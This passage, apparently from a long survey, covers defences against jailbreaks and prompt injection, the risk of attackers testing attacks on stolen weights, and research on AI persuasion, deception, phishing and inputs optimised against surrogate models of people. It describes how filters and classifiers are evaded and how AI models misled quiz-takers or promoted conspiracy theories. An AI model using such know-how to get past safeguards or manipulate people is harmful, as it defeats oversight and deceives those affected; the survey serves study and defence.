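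The filter in that study used the guarded model's own probabilities, so a thief who took the model could also compute the filter's scores. Those scores hardly helped a thief in 2023, because the search methods of the time couldn't find suffixes that were both effective and probable. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported attacks, adapted to such a filter, that scored as more probable than ordinary prompts. The test was very simple, since the model only had to avoid the word "purple".

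Perplexity filters also miss attacks in fluent language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the results. It had reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% in its developers' tests, but it made the fluent prompts succeed more often. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the defences.

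A separate classifier can screen text for its meaning as well as its probability. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, trained to block help with chemical weapons and similar harms. This version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and reads each reply together with its prompt. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations checks all traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses less than a fortieth of the computation of the team's single large classifier. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak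 that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

All of these testers queried a running system without access to its weights. A thief with the guarded model could compute the activations the probe reads, but wouldn't have the probe's weights unless they stole those too. The separate classifier is therefore probably more useful than the probe after a theft. But an attacker who also has the classifier can test inputs against both models before sending one to the deployed system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accordingly recommends protecting such classifiers as well as the main model. An operator could also use a classifier from another company, so that one break-in wouldn't expose both.

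Classifiers of this kind look for dangerous content, such as information about weapons. They give little protection against the prompt injections for which a stolen copy is most useful, because the hidden instruction can be as ordinary as a request to forward an invoice.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a defence. Before the main model runs, very small models draft several replies to each prompt, and an existing safety classifier reads the prompt and the drafts. If a jailbreak also works on the small models, their drafts reveal it. The team tested prompts that GCG and AutoDAN had optimised directly on large models. The method missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than a classifier that read only the prompt, although the improvement varied widely. It delayed replies to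 harmless prompts by 0.59%.

The attacks in that test targeted the main model and weren't designed to get past the small ones, so it wasn't the kind of adaptive test that *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) calls for. An attack that depends on fine details of the stolen model might also leave the drafts looking harmless.

### Limiting the damage

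Permissions limit what an attacker can do after taking control of the model. Ordinary software can enforce them, so a rule that blocks payments above $100 works equally well whether or not the attacker has the model's weights. Lowering a payment limit from $10,000 to $100 cuts the largest possible loss from one payment by 99%. A filter would have to stop 99 of every 100 attacks that now succeed to cut the expected loss by the same percentage.

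An agent with narrow permissions has only the access it needs for its current task. An assistant that summarises web pages doesn't need to send email, and one that books meetings may need to see when people are free but not what their appointments are about. This is less convenient, because users want assistants that can handle unexpected tasks, and somebody has to decide in advance what access each task requires.

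The software can ask a person to confirm actions that are expensive or hard to undo. For a payment, it should show the actual recipient and amount instead of the model's description, which the attacker may control. If a hidden instruction produces a fraudulent payment request 90% of the time and the user rejects four out of five such requests, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. People asked to approve hundreds of routine actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, so confirmation works best when it is rare.

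The operator can also separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Training such as SecAlign relies on the model to keep them apart, so a thief can test inputs against the copy until one works. A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. For example, one model, with no access to tools, reads an invoice and fills in a form that accepts only a date, an amount and a supplier from an approved list. Ordinary code checks the form, and a second model acts on it without seeing the invoice.

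A hidden instruction in the invoice can't reach the second model, because the form has no field for free text. It could still make the first model enter the wrong amount, so the payment limit is still needed. This design is too restrictive for some work, such as following a colleague's emailed instructions, where the untrusted text defines the task.

Some experimental evidence supports relying on ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that the only defence an adaptive attacker failed to beat used code to check the model's outputs. However, this kind of defence guarantees only what the code checks, and many harmful actions look like normal ones.

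### Should security depend on secret weights?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns how it works. Modern cryptography follows this principle by publishing the algorithm and keeping only a short key secret. AI developers who followed it would design their systems assuming that attackers have the model.

It is debatable whether weights are more like the algorithm or the key. A developer can keep them secret, like a key, while publishing the model's design. But a key is easy to replace, and the old one is then useless for new messages. Replacing a large model's weights can take another training run, and attacks on the old weights may still work on the new ones. PGP-Guard is closer to Kerckhoffs's idea because its method is public and each company can choose a new key.

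*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* argues for relying partly on secrecy, because robustness against an attacker who knows everything is too high a bar in many situations. It proposes testing defences with key parts hidden from the attacker, including the model's weights and any detection models.

No developer has yet built a language model that reliably resists these attacks, so keeping the weights secret at least delays attackers, who without a copy have to experiment on the deployed system, where the operator can see them. But a theft may go undetected, and the operator would then keep relying on secrecy after the attacker has a copy.

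Supporters of open weights counter that releasing them lets more people look for flaws. Nearly all published white-box attacks on language models used open-weight models, and Schwinn and Geisler could expose the weakness in circuit breakers only because they had the defended models' weights. Supporters often compare open weights to open-source software, where many independent reviewers can find bugs that the original programmers missed.

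Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that this comparison is weak. A programmer can read source code and see roughly what it does, but nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. Flaws in a model are also harder to fix. A software developer can often correct a few lines and send out an update, but light fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a model's weaknesses, and full retraining is expensive. Users who run the model themselves can also leave out any filter the developer supplies.

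Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness can currently favour attackers, because both sides can find flaws but only attackers can use them quickly. They expect to revisit this conclusion if cheap and reliable repairs appear, and they don't recommend one level of openness for every model. Their point about filters applies less to a hosted service, where the operator can still apply the same checks to every user after a theft.

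A developer could instead give selected outside researchers white-box access without publishing the weights. This would provide some of the benefit of independent testing, but each additional copy could leak, as Meta's LLaMA did.

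## How far people can be persuaded and deceived

Some safeguards around a deployed model depend on a person, such as an employee who has to approve large payments. An attacker can also try to persuade, manipulate or deceive that person.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief by giving reasons or making claims. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for example by frightening or rushing them so they don't stop to think. Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief. A phone call can combine all three if the caller pretends to be from the bank, lists suspicious payments and insists on an immediate transfer.

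Researchers often use "persuasion" broadly. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any communication that shapes, reinforces or changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Its experiments therefore include arguments for answers the persuader knows are wrong.

Most studies measure attitudes, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes as people's evaluations of an object, an idea or a policy. Researchers usually ask about these straight after the persuasion attempt. Fewer ask again weeks later, and fewer still record what people do. Studies usually report an average shift on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed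 sides.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

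The researchers then compared the effects of different changes to the chatbot:

| Change | Extra shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
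| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

For the third row, the team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need one of the largest models.

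The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

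False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When told to make things up, one large model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of producing so many claims.

The small benefit from personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about targeted messages. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had seemed to find a larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They put 900 people into short debates against either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age and politics. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time.

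That comparison mixes the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the personal data. A cleaner test compares GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected difference isn't statistically significant (P = 0.07). The estimate still favours personal data, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be large or zero.

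### AI against skilled people

Earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders produced conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to differences in context. Many of those studies used human persuaders with little skill or motivation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited stronger persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

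| Persuader | Average shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

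The advantage came largely from speed. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

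These experiments all took place in text, between strangers. A colleague or friend whom the target already trusts may do much better.

Liu and colleagues tested deception more directly, in an experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and were paid for correct ones. Other people were paid to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. In a separate group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the persuading.

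Participants working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. This fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did, so Claude's deception led to about 15 fewer correct answers in every 100. Participants chose the wrong answer Claude recommended 46% of the time, but that overstates its influence because they would have got about 30% wrong without any help. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was also more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, but not overall.

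### Conspiracy theories

Conversations with an AI model can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, even though believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group discussed something else. Belief fell more in the treated group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points.

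These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses of those data include 2,044 people, and the overall reduction in belief is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

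The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie raised average belief about as well as they lowered it, and participants trusted the AI more after it had argued for the theory. A later correction reversed the effect. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

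### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants from their 2025 experiments a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the study of expert persuaders, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

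The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better and did not fade significantly over two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested a similar dialogue after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Two months later, after a second attempt, people who had taken part in the dialogue were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The difference in how long the effects last may be because people keep hearing both sides argue about taxes or immigration, but may rarely hear an unusual theory defended once they have dropped it.

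The AI kept at least as large a share of its initial persuasive effect as human persuaders did. Its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections. This could have made its effect fade faster, because psychologists have long expected attitudes to last longer when people think an argument through than when they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise.

### From attitudes to actions

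A change in people's attitudes doesn't reliably predict what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

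The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it, so the AI was probably getting them to act on their existing beliefs.

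AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

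Signing a petition and giving away a few pence take little effort or money, and the researchers were paying everyone to take part. Real election campaigns, which have to win people's attention first, get much weaker results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on US campaign contact, such as visits and advertising, and found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero.

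These results are compatible with the chatbot experiments. In a general election, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and hear from both sides for months, and a visit has to affect a vote they cast later in private. The chatbot studies mostly asked about single policies, within minutes of a conversation that had no opposing speaker.

Some groups of people may respond even when the average effect is zero. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find such groups and then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

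### Phishing and a faked video call

Deception aimed at a single action can succeed far more often. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that looks genuine to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or type in a password. In 2024 a team led by Fred Heiding of Harvard sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts tailored to each person got 54%, as did emails that an AI researched and wrote without help. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the tailored emails could be from about 35% to 75%.

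A much larger study, led by Grant Ho and published in 2025, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The click rate varied widely with the email's story. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. More than half of the employees clicked on at least one email. Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for an email than untrained ones.

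Clicking a phishing link doesn't always lead to theft, because the victim may still notice the fraud or refuse to enter a password. But in early 2024, fraudsters deceived an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, into transferring about HK$200 million (US$25 million). The employee first received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction, and suspected phishing. The fraudsters then held a video call with faked versions of the financial officer and other colleagues, which removed the employee's doubts. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

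The faked video worked because it defeated the check the employee relied on. Calling the financial officer back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however realistic the faces looked.

### Why deception can work when persuasion barely does

A fraudster usually doesn't have to change the victim's opinions. Arup's employee already accepted the financial officer's authority and only had to believe that the people on the call were real.

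A persuader has to overcome what a person already believes, while a fraudster benefits from it. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a factual belief, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then hears evidence that would be three times as likely if the belief were false. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the person is still 75% sure. If 95% of the password notices an employee receives are genuine, the odds that a new one is genuine start at 19 to 1, and a perfect imitation gives the employee no reason to lower them.

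The petition experiments fit this explanation, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. The quiz also fits, because few people have settled views on trivia, and a persuader could lower their accuracy by 15 points within minutes.

How long the effect must last also depends on the goal. A transfer made in a moment of confusion may be impossible to reverse, even if the victim realises the truth an hour later. But a persuader who wants a vote in November needs the new attitude to last until then.

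The two kinds of result also measure different things. A click rate is the share of people who acted, while an attitude study averages the change in everyone's attitudes, including the many whose attitudes hardly changed. A fraudster who needs only one employee, no matter which, to fall for the trick can succeed even with a low click rate. If each of 50 employees has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is more than 99%.

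### Limits on a would-be manipulator

People remember earlier attempts to persuade them. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came almost entirely from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants followed Claude's advice 73% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, and 61% of the time afterwards. They followed human persuaders' advice no less often after confidently rejecting one of their false arguments.

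Repeated exposure doesn't always protect people, though. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which remained a week later. People who had seen manipulative messages repeatedly recovered less well from them. They may not have recognised the manipulation, whereas participants in the quiz had a good chance of spotting a wrong answer.

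Targets also warn each other. If each of 50 employees has an independent 5% chance of reporting a phishing email, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it, and the company can then block the link and alert everyone else. The attacker can reduce this risk by contacting only one person, but the attack then succeeds only if that person falls for it.

Finding out what works is slow. A fraudster learns quickly whether someone clicked, but someone who wants to change attitudes has to detect small differences among people who vary a lot. To have an 80% chance of telling which of two messages is better, at the usual standard of significance, a researcher needs roughly this many people for each message:

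n = 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's responses and d is the true difference between the messages. If s is 20 points and d is one point, n is 6,400, so the test needs 12,800 people. If each conversation lasts 14 minutes, the median in the tests against human experts, the test takes about 3,000 hours of people's time. Measuring whether the effect lasts adds months. The time required is one reason to try messages on simulated people first.

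Even a good average result is a poor guide to how a particular person will respond. Some participants in the quiz followed Claude's advice on every question and others on only one in ten. Basic personal data doesn't seem to help much in predicting what will persuade whom, since it added less than half a point to the chatbots' effect on political attitudes. An attacker who needs one specific employee to approve a payment can't choose a more gullible one instead, and may get only one attempt before that employee becomes suspicious.

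## Inputs optimised against models of human perception and choice

An attacker can train a model to predict how people respond, then search for inputs that work on the model. The model is a surrogate for people, who can't be copied, much like an open language model attacked in place of a closed one. The inputs work on people only to the extent that the model predicts their behaviour accurately. Researchers have tried this with pictures, simple choices and advertisements, and some have begun to build surrogates for individual people.

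### Pictures seen for a moment

Ordinary adversarial pictures, such as the panda that a network classified as a gibbon, have little effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make some that affect people too. Their surrogate was a group of ten image networks, some with an added layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They used gradient descent to find a change that made the whole group classify a cat as a dog, for example. Each pixel value could move by up to 32 of its 255 levels, which is visible but doesn't stop an unhurried viewer from recognising the cat.

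The team showed the pictures to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to press a button for cat or dog. Any change that spoils a picture could cause mistakes, so the team also tested the same changes turned upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Most people made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data.

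Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the changes could push people towards a particular answer. They altered pictures of other things, such as an airplane, so that the networks would classify them as a dog or a cat, and made people choose between the two animals. People chose the intended animal significantly more often than chance. The effect was significant among the quicker answers but not among the slowest.

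### Unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much fainter changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment they made two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette. One version moved the networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants looked at both and picked the one that was more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone who preferred the cleaner picture would choose the same one for both questions, so this design can separate a real push towards "cat" from a difference in quality.

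The 389 participants agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the faintest change, they agreed 52% of the time, while a network not used in the search agreed 85.3% of the time. If the change decided some answers and the rest were coin flips, it decided about 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's. People made few mistakes when naming the object in a single altered picture, even with the largest change.

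Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks perceive adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess how a machine would label a picture designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that this agreement is weak and varies a lot across people and pictures. It attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and reports that agreement fell to near chance in better-controlled experiments. That criticism concerns pictures with obvious patterns, and is harder to apply to the omelette pictures, where people compared two nearly identical pictures and their answers depended on the question.

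### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network a much better surrogate for people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared ordinary image networks with adversarially trained ones of the same design. They ran projected gradient descent on each network and showed the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal.

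About 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal when the pictures were made with the best robust network. When the team aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Pictures made with the ordinary network did not have this targeted effect, and neither did pictures blended with part of a real photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit on the size of the change.

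That limit was 30, on the same root-sum-of-squares measure as the guarantee from randomised smoothing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, a change of 30 would move each one by about 20 of its 255 levels, slightly more than the largest change in the omelette experiment. The search could make 100 pictures in five minutes on a single processor, although training a robust network took about eight days on four.

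Whether these pictures fool people is debatable. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the effect. The search may have found an efficient way to draw the second animal into the picture, in which case someone who reports a dog is partly right. Elsayed and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that once an unhurried person sees something different, researchers need another way to decide the correct answer.

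### Driving cells in the visual cortex

Experiments on animals can test a surrogate model against the brain. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a deep network to model the pathway that recognises objects in the primate brain. They used the network to synthesise images that should strongly activate chosen sites in V4, an intermediate region of the visual cortex, then showed them to monkeys while recording from those sites.

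The images pushed activity at the chosen sites above the levels that occur naturally. The team could also control many sites at once with some independence, driving some and not others, although they say the method isn't perfect yet. Later work fits a "digital twin", a model that predicts the responses of recorded cells. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes starting from noise and searching for the images that excite a cell most and least.

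An attacker would care more about influencing emotion than early vision. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a model of the human amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and a search for images that strongly activate the model. This demonstrates control over the model rather than a brain, so it is weaker evidence than the recordings from monkeys.

### Steering people's choices

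The closest human parallel to an attack on a copied model is an experiment in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). In the main task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a one-cent reward. Before each choice, a program secretly sets which squares carry a reward. The program is designed to get the person to favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

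The team first trained the surrogate on choices that 484 people had made in an earlier study. The surrogate is a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary of the past after each choice and its outcome, then predicts the probability of each possible next choice. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the choice the person made. The team kept the network very small, with ten units at most, partly so that its predictions wouldn't go badly wrong in situations unlike the training data.

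They then froze the surrogate and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary received the surrogate's internal summary, assigned the next rewards, and scored a point whenever the surrogate picked the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with live participants. The team tested 18 combinations of settings in 2,000 simulated games each and kept the best.

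The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 new people. The surrogate no longer made choices. It followed each person's choices and updated its summary, which the adversary used to assign the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. The surrogate had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so most of the effect carried over to people.

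The adversary controls which rewards people see. Early on, it rewards the target repeatedly until the person settles on it. It then places the other square's rewards on trials when the person is unlikely to choose that square. If the person has an 80% chance of choosing the target whenever a reward is available, they will collect about 20 of the target's 25 rewards but only about five of the other square's. The adversary also adapts to the person. If someone tends to try the other square once and then switch back, it puts a reward on that square just after they leave.

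These tactics depend on having the right surrogate. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the surrogate for people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data did similarly badly against Q-learning, at 55%.

A second task tested an adversary that gets no information about the participant. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it put more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The surrogate was trained on data from 770 people. Over 350 trials, 139 new participants made an average of 11.7 errors each, a small increase from 9.5 when the order was random.

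The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. One adversary, playing the partner, learned to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings more equal, also succeeded, so the same method can serve a cooperative goal.

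The participants had no reason to prefer either square, only pennies were at stake, and the adversary controlled everything they learned about the game. Attackers outside the laboratory rarely have that much control, and their targets usually already have habits and opinions.

### Optimised advertisements

A model of people's past clicks can also be a surrogate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta, which already offered advertisers a language model that rewrites their text. The team collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version people clicked more. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that the reward model scored highly. The training also penalised long text and large departures from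 the original model's writing. Without such limits, a search can exploit a surrogate's mistakes and find text that scores well but doesn't appeal to people.

Meta tested the result for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. It assigned half of them the new model and the other half a version trained only to imitate good advertisements. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7% in relative terms, so a rate of 3% would become 3.2%. Some of the gain may have come from having more variations to choose from, because advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more of them and Facebook's system favours those that perform best. Advertisers could also edit or ignore the suggestions.

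Meta's reward model learned from very large numbers of real responses, and it mainly learned what works on people in general. The same is true of the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to choose a chatbot's replies.

### Simulated people

A language model can imitate a particular person if it has enough information about them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. To simulate someone, they put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods' answers matched the person's own on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

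| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives the better-known figure from the original version, in which simulations built from interviews were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. In the latest version, always choosing the most common answer scores about 75% by the same measure, so the interviews help, but less than the 85% figure suggests.

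An attacker wouldn't usually have a two-hour interview with the target. But when Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so a smaller amount of personal writing might be nearly as useful.

Predicting opinions is easier than predicting decisions. In games with real money, knowing more about a person didn't help predict their choices. The simulations did no better than guessing the average choice, partly because they behaved more like people who care only about earnings.

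To choose a message, an attacker needs to predict how people will react to it. Park and colleagues tested simulations of people's reactions against five published experiments. Simulations using interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of about five, and those using only demographic details by about eight. They still ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes. An attacker who only wants the best of several messages may not mind exaggeration if the ranking is right. But five experiments are too few to rely on, and the effects of good messages may differ from each other much less than the effects in these experiments did.

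Other studies find the same exaggeration. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) gave real and simulated people the same pro-environmental messages. On a measure of consumption, the real people's average score rose by about 0.017, while the averages for two kinds of simulated people rose by 0.139 and 0.246. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used simulations based on detailed profiles to predict how people would respond if organ donation or green energy were the default, and the resulting estimates of the effect were substantially biased.

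A simulation can also get the average ranking right while failing to distinguish one person from another. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people and their simulations how far various uses of personal data violated privacy. The simulations' average ranking of the situations was close to people's, with a correlation of 0.88. But where researchers could compare individuals, the correlation between people and their own simulations was near zero. The individual correlation is the relevant one for an attacker targeting a particular employee.

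No published study seems to have optimised messages against simulations built from interviews and then tested the messages on real people. The nearest recent work, *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), uses simpler simulations. It describes a program built to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire, which learned from recorded conversations which style of persuasion to use at each turn. With residents simulated by a language model, the program succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 81% for a language model with no special training. When people played the residents, the program succeeded 79% of the time and the model without special training 74%.

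Someone who trusted the simulation would have discarded the method that later did best, but the human result was close. The trained program succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the untrained model in 42 of 54; the percentages are averages across the characters. The participants were also acting, so the study can't establish what would make a real resident leave home.

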